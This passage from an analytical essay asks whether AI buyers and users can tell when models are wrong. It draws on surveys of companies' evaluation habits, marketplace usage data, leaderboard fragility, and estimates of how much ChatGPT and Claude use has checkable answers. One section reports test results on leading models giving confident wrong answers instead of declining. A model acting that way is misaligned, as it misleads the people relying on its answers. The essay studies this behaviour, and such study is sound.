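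By the usual statistical conventions, a company would need about 220 invoices to detect a difference like this reliably, or about 440 if the models' errors were unrelated. The approval example required 870 ratings per model from the good raters and 60,000 from the weak ones. As long as the records are right, the script catches every error and never rejects a correct answer. It also ignores tone, so a friendlier model gets no advantage.

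The test also shows that B usually leaves a field blank when it can't read it, while A usually guesses. If an error costs more than 3.5 times as much as a blank, the company should buy B, even though B got fewer invoices right.

### How many companies test like this

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed AI agents and surveyed 306 people who build them, 86 of whom had a system in use or on trial. The interviewed teams typically tried the most powerful models they could get and kept the one that worked best in their product. But 15 of the 20 had no set of test cases with known answers. They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring after launch, so their choices depended partly on the same signals AI companies collect.

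Of the five teams that built a test set, one had experts write the answers from scratch and four used material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. Teams in several fields started with a few agreed answers, then added real cases that experts had reviewed.

Most companies have work that is harder to check than invoices. Two of the interviewed teams needed months to collect and label data, and one that handled medical insurance learned of errors only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Teams whose agents wrote code could check it quickly by running it.

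Among the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the results, 52% used another AI model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Some teams had experts review the answers the AI judge was unsure about, along with a random sample of the rest. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events for people who build agents, so ordinary buyers probably test less.

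van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, found similar habits in interviews with 19 people who build products on other companies' models. Twelve began with "vibe checks", in which they tried a few requests and judged the answers by feel. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes that people who do this test different tasks and apply their own standards, so two colleagues can easily disagree about the same model. Seventeen of the 19 collected user feedback, but six doubted the value of simple ratings. One, who worked on legal research, said that a thumbs-down couldn't reveal which of several possible failures had occurred.

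Many teams also struggled to use their test results because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the model, their instructions or the search tool that supplied the model with documents. A company could therefore drop the more accurate of two models because its own search tool had found the wrong file.

Both sets of interviews date from 2025, and companies may test more carefully now. Official surveys suggest that many never choose a model. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK government's technology department (DSIT), surveyed 3,500 businesses in early 2025. Of those using AI for language tasks, 71% had bought ready-made software. Small firms often decided by trial and error, and one called its approach "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary". Larger firms more often calculated the return on their investment, which measures savings better than errors.

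According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used AI by June 2026. They got it mostly through free or purchased software. A business that buys an accounting package usually gets whichever model the software company picked, so that company would have to run the invoice test.

Companies say they check AI output. In DSIT's survey, 84% of businesses using AI reported at least some human checking and 67% reported significant checking. In *The 2026 State of AI for Business and Finance*, a survey by the vendor AlphaSense, 79% of users said they always or often verified AI output, and 62% said a bad output had caused them problems at least once. DSIT surveyed the person in charge of technology at each business, who may not know what colleagues do. In KPMG's survey of employees, 66% said they had relied on AI output without checking it.

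A clerk who corrects every error model A makes still doesn't learn whether model B would have made fewer.

### What buyers pay for

Managers say accuracy matters most. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) surveyed 3,003 US managers in July. Of those at companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% called accurate, high-quality output very important when deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. Security followed at 75% and legal requirements at 73%. Total cost ranked eighth of 12 factors, at 52%. Among companies of this size that had changed their AI set-up in the past year, 49% gave better quality or performance as a major reason, 48% gave security and 22% gave lower cost.

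The survey didn't show how these managers had judged accuracy. Almost anyone would call accuracy important, and "quality or performance" could mean speed or better writing.

Records of what companies use are more reliable. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Three of the four economists work for Amazon or Microsoft. They measured models by an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines eight benchmarks of skills such as science and programming. The index measures tested accuracy, but not on the buyers' own questions.

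Buyers pay more for models that score higher. Each extra point on the index goes with a price about 3.9% higher. But the score alone explains only about 10% of the variation in prices, and models with nearly the same score can differ in price a hundredfold.

Much of the demand is for models well below the best. In late 2025, the models people used had an average score of 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation, while the best available model scored over 0.7. The higher score for programming fits the optimists' claim that people pay for accuracy where they can check it, since programmers can run the code but people who order translations often can't read the result. A cheap model may also translate well enough, and the data can't separate these explanations.

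Buyers also switch models quickly. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of all usage, and none had existed that February. But users seldom switched companies when a new model came out. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models barely changed. Google's cheap, fast Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly added new usage instead of taking it from rivals.

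The shift to Claude 3.7 began immediately, so most customers who moved can't have run a month-long pilot first. But the usage data would look the same whether a company spent an hour checking the new model on a ready set of test cases or upgraded without checking because it trusted Anthropic.

In the Azure records for mid-2025, just over half of firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the others gave one model more than 90% of their work, which Demirer and colleagues read as a sign that these firms were experimenting. This pattern would fit firms trying several models and keeping the best, but the records don't show what the firms measured in their trials.

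### Price, speed, security and existing contracts

Comparing companies that sell the same model can separate the effect of price from that of accuracy. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open model, whose internal parameters are public, and its answers should be about equally accurate whoever runs it. In Demirer's data, a seller that charged 10% less for the same model got about 12% more usage. Some of the extra usage comes from OpenRouter's software, which sends requests to cheaper sellers unless the customer chooses one.

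Customers also care about speed. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that 77.1% of the default settings it observed for choosing between sellers prioritized performance, such as speed, over the lowest price. Sellers of the same model often charge similar prices but differ widely in speed, so a faster one can be worth paying slightly more for. Speed seems to matter less for agents that work in the background. In Pan's survey, 66% of systems could take minutes or longer to respond.

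Price matters less in the choice between models. Open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score, yet they had only about a quarter of OpenRouter usage in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks miss real differences in quality, or that buyers worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand. Under the first explanation, buyers notice quality that the tests don't measure, while under the second they stay with closed models for reasons other than accuracy.

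Security rules and contracts can remove a model from consideration before anyone tests it. Some teams in Pan's interviews used open models because regulations barred them from sending sensitive data outside. During the period Demirer and colleagues studied, Amazon's and Google's clouds sold Anthropic's models while Azure sold OpenAI's. A company that already used Azure could have chosen carefully among the models there and never tried Claude. Existing contracts may also help explain why 73% of the largest companies in Morning Consult's survey had approved or were using Microsoft Copilot, since many offices already run on Microsoft software.

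There are few documented cases of a company changing supplier because of its own tests. One account is *rent the model own the evals*, an essay by LightSource, which builds its product on other companies' models. LightSource reports that Claude is now the best model for several of its tasks, that the answer was different six months earlier, and that changing models takes days. But the essay promotes the company's own approach and doesn't show what most buyers do.

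Many customers don't switch models. One team in Pan's interviews kept using old models because it had built its product around their behaviour and newer models broke it. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* calls it surprising that older models keep users on OpenRouter, where switching is so easy, and suggests that experimenting may be more of a burden than it seems. A set of cases with known answers would reduce that burden, because a company could reuse it for every new model. The optimists' premise that switching is easy therefore depends partly on whether companies have built such a set.

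### Choosing from a leaderboard

Companies without their own tests can consult public rankings. Several of van der Maden's interviewees used benchmarks and leaderboards to narrow their choice of model, though one called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for the product itself.

Rankings built from users' votes can depend on very few votes. MIT's *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026) describes a method for finding the votes that most affect a ranking. In one ranking, removing two of more than 57,000 votes put a different model on top. In another, which used expert raters and better questions, changing the top model required removing 83 of 2,575 votes. Many of the influential votes looked like mistakes, because the voter chose the answer that seemed clearly worse.

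The researchers searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. Removing two votes at random would almost never have changed which model came first. Their result shows that the top two models were nearly tied, so a buyer who picked the wrong one would lose little if the votes measured what the buyer needed. The bigger problem is that the votes may not measure that, because voters ask their own questions and may reward a pleasant style. A model with a plain style that processes invoices perfectly could rank twentieth and never make the shortlist, whichever of the top two models came first.

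### When the buyer isn't the user

The managers in Morning Consult's survey choose tools that other people will use. In Pan's survey, 52% of the agents mainly served a company's own employees and 40% served its customers. So the buyer learns about errors mostly from complaints. If staff notice half of the errors and report one in ten of those, the buyer hears about 5% of them.

Users may also like something that a product's makers consider a fault. One of van der Maden's interviewees watched people try a voice assistant that sometimes did something only roughly related to their request. The technical staff saw a bug, but a user thought the assistant had done just what they wanted. The user may well have been right, since the developers were guessing what the person had meant, but there would be no such doubt about whether an invoice was correct.

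Many employees choose AI tools for themselves. ONS found that 55% of British employees used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that much of the AI use at work involves no purchasing decision by the employer.

### Models that guess

In the invoice example, the company did better with the model that left blanks than with the one that guessed. Artificial Analysis measures similar behavior in its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the test counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The table shows the test's autumn 2026 results beside Morning Consult's figures for the largest companies.

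| Company | Guessing rate of a leading model | Largest companies that had approved or were using its platform |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 44% (ChatGPT Enterprise) |
| Anthropic | 50% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 20% (Claude) |
| Google | 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 47% (Gemini) |

There is no clear pattern, and three companies would be too few to establish one. The survey also took place in July, before the autumn tests, so it can't show whether buyers reacted to them. The data show at most that frequent guessing hasn't kept a company from winning a large share of business customers. The companies rank differently by share of business spending on direct access to models, which LightSource quotes as 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google.

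Buyers could have good reasons not to mind. A model's share of wrong answers is

(1 − k) × g,

where k is the share of questions it answers correctly and g is its guessing rate. A model that guesses 59% of the time but knows 91% of the answers is wrong on about 5.3% of questions. One that guesses 11% of the time but knows only half of the answers is wrong on 5.5%. They make about equally many errors, and the first is far more useful. Guessing also matters less when the answer is in a document that the company supplies, as with an invoice, or when the model can look it up.

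Tested accuracy matters more when a wrong answer has serious consequences and is hard to spot. A company that asks a model about drug interactions or tax rules would want to know how often the model makes up facts. A test that counts unanswered questions and wrong answers separately would show this, but a single accuracy score would not, and user ratings probably wouldn't either, because a confident guess can look just like a correct answer.

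A cloud company that sells several developers' models could measure how much seeing test results changes which model businesses choose. It would recruit businesses that were about to pick a model and have specialists prepare a few hundred cases with known answers from each one's own work. A random half would see how every available model scored, and the other half would choose as they normally do. The researchers would record each choice, the price, any security or contract restrictions, and whether the business had changed models six months later. If businesses that didn't see the scores picked the more accurate model nearly as often as those that did, buyers' ordinary methods would already lead them to accurate models. If the businesses that saw the scores picked the more accurate model much more often, most buyers want accuracy but can't judge it on their own, and cheap testing would improve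 the market. If they saw the scores and still chose mainly by price, speed or existing contracts, a more accurate model wouldn't win the sale even when the buyer knew about it.

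## How much AI use has answers that users can check?

Few companies test models on their own past cases, so the optimists' argument mostly depends on people noticing errors as they work. Their first premise is that failures show up quickly in many of the tasks people pay AI to do. Whether that is true of most AI use depends on what people ask for. OpenAI, Anthropic and the model marketplace OpenRouter have published data on those requests, but they sorted them by topic or output, not by how easy the answers are to check.

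### Three classes of task

| Class | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Failure shows at once | The usual user would notice a serious error just by reading or using the result | A script that crashes, an edit of the user's own email, a poster with a misspelled name |
| Checkable with effort | The usual user wouldn't notice, but could find the error in much less time than the task would take | A date or a price, a summary of a report that the user has |
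| Not checkable by the usual user | The usual user would have to be an expert, redo the work or wait a long time | A diagnosis, a contract clause, a translation into a language the user can't read |

Small talk, role-play and fiction have no correct answer, so they don't belong in any of these classes. They still count in the total, because developers collect ratings on them too.

Many tasks are hard to classify by whether users can check the answers. Users notice when a program crashes, but a program with a security hole runs normally. A bilingual user can check a translation in a minute, but someone who needed the translation can't. Users can see whether a generated picture shows a mushroom, but someone who uploads a photo to ask whether a mushroom is edible can't check the answer. Users soon find out whether advice on fixing a tap was right, which isn't true of advice on what to eat.

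The low estimates below count only tasks where a failure is immediately obvious. The high estimates also count tasks whose answers users could check with effort, and most tasks where it is unclear whether users could check.

### Consumer use of ChatGPT

The best-known data come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a paper by economists at OpenAI and several universities. It used a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. By the end of that period, about 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, 24% sought information, 24% asked for help with writing and 4.2% involved programming. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

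A language model gave each message a single label, such as "translation" or "how-to advice", and the team grouped the labels into topics. No person read the messages. Under the instructions, which OpenAI has published, the model picks the capability that the user wants. It also decides whether the message counts as work, with "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example that does and "does ice reduce pimples?" as one that doesn't. The labels don't record whether the user could read the translation or knew enough to judge the advice.

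The sample also leaves out business accounts. OpenAI continues the series in *Signals individual data* (2026), which uses a million messages a month from adults who haven't opted out of training. It covers the plans that individuals manage, from Free to Pro, and excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI says the data therefore probably underrepresent business and technical use.

*Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) gives the September 2026 shares for most topics. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts information seeking at about one message in five. The last two columns are rough calculations from those shares, not OpenAI's figures.

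| Topic | Share of messages | Counted in the low estimate | Counted in the high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.1% | None | Half: 14.1 |
| Writing | 21.4% | A quarter: 5.4 | Three quarters: 16.1 |
| Seeking information | About 20% | None | All: 20 |
| Images and other media | 8.8% | Half: 4.4 | All: 8.8 |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 4.6% | All: 4.6 | All: 4.6 |
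| Small talk, personal matters, other | About 17% | None | None |
| Total | 100% | 14% | 64% |

The fractions for writing come from *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026), which labelled 37,845 conversations from the public WildChat logs. About a quarter of the writing conversations were edits of the user's own text, about a quarter were fiction and a little over a quarter were translations. The low estimate counts only the edits as checkable, and the high estimate counts everything except fiction. WildChat users aren't typical ChatGPT users, so the real fractions could be quite different.

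Half is a guess at how much practical guidance users can check. Tutoring is the largest part of this category, and a pupil can check an explanation in a textbook but may not realize it needs checking. If none of the category counted as checkable, the high estimate would drop to about 50%.

The same method gives similar results for the original paper. The low estimate is 4.2 + 24 ÷ 4, or about 10%, and the high estimate is 4.2 + 18 + 24 + 14.5, or about 61%. Both estimates leave out images, maths and data analysis.

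Consumer use has moved away from the tasks that are easiest to check. In July 2024, programming, maths and data analysis made up 13.5% of messages, writing 34.1% and images and other media 2.0%. By the low estimate, users could check the answers to about 23% of messages that month, compared with 14% two years later. Some of this drop probably comes from programmers moving to agents. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that Codex is likely shifting technical work out of the chat window, and so out of this data.

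Several other sources suggest that consumer use is mostly personal and that some of it concerns subjects where errors are serious. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations for a year. Health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten. The participants had chosen to take part, so they may not be typical. A separate study with the same title as the OpenAI paper, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found that about 80% of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan were unrelated to work.

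### Is work easier to check?

The optimists talk mostly about work, where people have a reason to care whether the answer was right. However, work-related messages fell from 51.6% of consumer ChatGPT use in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. In *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, Rijo notes that OpenAI restated the earlier months when it enlarged the sample. The difference between the 2025 paper's figure for non-work use (above 70%) and the new series' figure (67.8%) therefore doesn't mean that people have started to use ChatGPT more for work.

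Work messages look somewhat easier to check. Ma and colleagues report that OpenAI's average mix for them is 39.6% writing, 24.6% practical guidance, 13.8% technical help and 11.4% information seeking. With the same fractions as before, the low estimate of the checkable share is about 24% (13.8 + 9.9) and the high estimate is about 67%. These estimates leave out images, and without them the estimates for all messages in September 2026 would be 10% and 55%.

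According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as outside it. These uses give them a result to inspect.

But the answers to many work questions are harder to check than a bug fix. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions is the largest category of work requests in the United States, at 21.6%. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7%. A manager who asks which of two job candidates to hire will see how the one they hire performs, but not how the other would have. So the optimists can't assume that users will be able to spot a wrong answer just because they asked the question at work.

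### Claude's chats and business traffic

Anthropic's Economic Index is a similar series about Claude. Its June 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026) sorts conversations in the chat product and Cowork, an agent for office work and other long tasks, by what Claude produced. About a third of conversations produced conversational answers, such as explanations and guidance. Another third produced written deliverables, such as reports and presentations, and about a sixth produced code and technical work.

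The low estimate includes all of the code (16.7% of conversations) and a quarter of the written work (8.3%), for a total of 25%. The high estimate includes the code, three quarters of the written work (25%), all the explanations (17%) and half the guidance (5.5%), for a total of about 64%, the same as for ChatGPT. The weakest step is applying fractions from Australian ChatGPT logs to Claude's documents, many of which are longer than an email.

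Earlier Economic Index reports found much more coding, 35% in the February 2026 data according to The Decoder. Those reports matched each conversation to a job task, so a question about why a program fails counted as programming. The June report would count the same conversation as an explanation if Claude produced one. The person could test that explanation by trying the fix, so 25% is probably a little low.

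Claude's typical user is also better able to check answers than ChatGPT's. People in computing and mathematical jobs made up roughly 30% of respondents to Anthropic's survey and, according to Anthropic, a similar share of Claude use, compared with 4% of US workers. The survey relied on frequent users who chose to answer, but the difference is large.

Coding is even more common in business traffic, which companies' software sends to Claude automatically through an API. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that coding made up about 44% of this traffic in Anthropic's September 2025 data, compared with 36% of use on the Claude.ai site. Administrative tasks were also common. Counting only coding as checkable gives a low estimate of 44%. If users could also check half of the remaining 56%, a slightly smaller share than in Claude's chats, the high estimate would be 72%.

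Coding has probably grown since then. According to Anthropic's March 2026 report, coding tasks are still moving from the Claude.ai site to more automated work through the API.

### Shares of tokens

OpenRouter measures use in tokens (word fragments). Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues analysed 100 trillion of them in *State of AI* (2025). In an OpenRouter chart, programming's share of tokens rose from 11% to around 50% between May and November 2025.

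Counting only programming gives a low estimate of 50% for November, and adding half of the remaining tokens gives a high estimate of 75%. The same method gives 11% and about 56% for May. Because these estimates can change this much in six months, they are a poor basis for claims about AI use a year later.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, so programming makes up a larger share of its traffic than of AI use as a whole. People who pay for ChatGPT or Claude directly don't appear in OpenRouter's data.

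### Shares of revenue

The revenue estimate is the weakest, because it depends on how much each kind of work earns. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses. Suppose that the business share is only half, that business use is as easy to check as API traffic, and that the other half resembles Claude's chats. Using the low estimates, the share of revenue from tasks where failure shows at once is

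0.5 × 44% + 0.5 × 25% ≈ 35%.

For the high estimate, suppose instead that businesses supply nine tenths of the revenue. Then

0.9 × 72% + 0.1 × 64% ≈ 71%.

The nine tenths is an assumption, chosen to make the estimate generous. The low estimate is probably too low, because API customers pay by the token and coding uses more tokens than most tasks. If each coding request brought in three times as much money as each non-coding request, coding would supply about 70% of API revenue instead of 44%, and the low estimate would rise to about 48%. Counting individual subscribers who pay mainly for Claude Code would raise it further.

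A similar calculation for OpenAI would probably give lower figures if consumer subscriptions bring in much of its revenue. Non-work messages made up about three quarters of requests on ChatGPT's Free plan in September 2026, and 57.6% on Go, the other plan where OpenAI shows advertisements. OpenAI can earn advertising revenue from those users as long as they keep coming back, even if they never renew a subscription. The optimists' argument about lost subscriptions doesn't apply to Free users, although they can still leave.

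### The estimates together

These are rough calculations from published shares. Each row describes a different set of users.

| Measure | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages: ChatGPT consumer plans, September 2026 | 14% (4.6 + 4.4 + 5.4) | 64% (4.6 + 8.8 + 16.1 + 20 + 14.1) |
| Conversations: Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | 25% (16.7 + 8.3) | 64% (16.7 + 25 + 17 + 5.5) |
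| Requests: Claude's API, 2025 | 44% (coding only) | 72% (44 + half of 56) |
| Tokens: OpenRouter, November 2025 | 50% (programming only) | 75% (50 + half of 50) |
| Revenue: Anthropic, assumed split | 35% (half business) | 71% (nine tenths business) |

All of the high estimates are above half and none of the low ones are, so the claim that most AI use has checkable answers depends on counting tasks that take some effort to check, such as looking up a fact or comparing a summary with the original. The optimists' narrower premise was that failure shows quickly. On the low estimates, this applies to about one in seven consumer ChatGPT messages and perhaps a third to a half of Anthropic's revenue.

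### Why the measures differ

The figures differ partly because OpenAI's series excludes the coding agent and the business accounts where checkable work is most common, while OpenRouter's customers are the people most likely to do that work.

Task size is the main reason that counting AI use by messages and by tokens gives different results. In Anthropic's June data on work conversations, building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. An app therefore uses at least 15 times as many tokens as an explanation, though each counts as one conversation.

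To see how much this matters, suppose that ChatGPT's technical messages, 4.6% of the total, each used 15 times as many tokens as the others. They would then account for

(4.6 × 15) ÷ (4.6 × 15 + 95.4) ≈ 42%

of all tokens. A topic can be a small part of what people ask and close to half of what the computers do. The real ratio for ChatGPT is probably smaller, since many technical questions are short, but coding agents make it larger. Users of Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic.

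Tokens are a poor guide to how much an error matters, however. A wrong answer about whether two drugs are safe together can be one line long. Anthropic found that conversations about higher-paid work generally use more tokens, but the relationship is noisy. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

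Subscription revenue is hard to divide among uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone pays a monthly fee and makes 100 requests, 10 of them for code. Code is then 10% of their requests, but about 63% of their tokens if each coding request uses 15 times as many tokens as each other request. If they would cancel without the coding help, the company could reasonably credit code with the whole fee. Another subscriber might use the chatbot for code all month but keep paying only because it helps them with their divorce.

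The best way to measure the share of AI use with checkable answers depends on which signal we want to trust. For a developer that trains on thumbs ratings, the share of messages matters most, because each answer gets at most one rating, however long it is. The share of revenue matters for renewals. Customers could reward accuracy by renewing even if most thumbs ratings come from conversations where users can't judge accuracy.

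### Checkable answers that nobody checks

The high estimates count answers that people could check, whether or not they do. Let L be the low estimate, H the high estimate and v the share of the "checkable with effort" answers that users really check. The share of use where the user finds out is then about

L + v(H − L).

Users can judge 14% of ChatGPT's consumer messages without checking, plus 49% times v, where v is the share of checkable answers they check. They would have to check about 72% of those answers to judge half of all messages. To judge the answers behind half of Anthropic's revenue, they would have to check about 42%. In Yazan's experiment, 41% of people looked at the web for every question, and people at home probably check less. If users check one in five checkable answers, they can judge about 24% of ChatGPT messages and the answers behind 42% of Anthropic's revenue.

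The formula favors the optimistic view because it assumes that checks always succeed and that users spot every failure that is immediately visible. All the low estimates also assume that users can see every fault in code, including security holes. This matters most for the API and OpenRouter, where the low estimate consists entirely of code.

Another problem with business traffic is that often no person reads the answers. Nearly eight in ten of the business interactions in Anthropic's 2025 data were automated. If a company's software sends Claude 10,000 customer emails to sort by topic, its staff could check any one answer in seconds but may look at none. An automatic test like the one in the invoice example could catch errors, but only if the company had built one.

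Agents also give people fewer chances to object. A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude made more of its own decisions in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of the 31 kinds of output, and this held when the same model did the work. Whether the person then reads the finished article carefully or publishes it unread, the developer gets no follow-up message to learn from.

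As more AI use moves from chats to agents, the share of tokens used for checkable work may rise while the number of human reactions falls. OpenRouter's figures for 2025 are consistent with a rise in checkable work's share. These data don't directly measure the number of reactions, because none of the three companies reports how many answers drew any reaction.

An AI company could replace the guesses in these estimates with measurements. It would draw a random sample of requests from its chat, coding and business products, and have specialists plant a realistic error in a copy of each answer. People similar to the original users would work with those copies without knowing which answers were faulty, and the researchers would record how many errors they found and how long it took. The company would total the results by messages, tokens and revenue. If people found most of the errors within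 a minute or two on the requests that brought in most of the money, the optimists' first premise would hold for commercial use as a whole. If they did so only for code, the premise would hold for one large and growing part of the market. If they could find the errors in the study but real users rarely looked for them, according to the company's logs, the answers would be checkable but their ratings would still be weak evidence of correctness.
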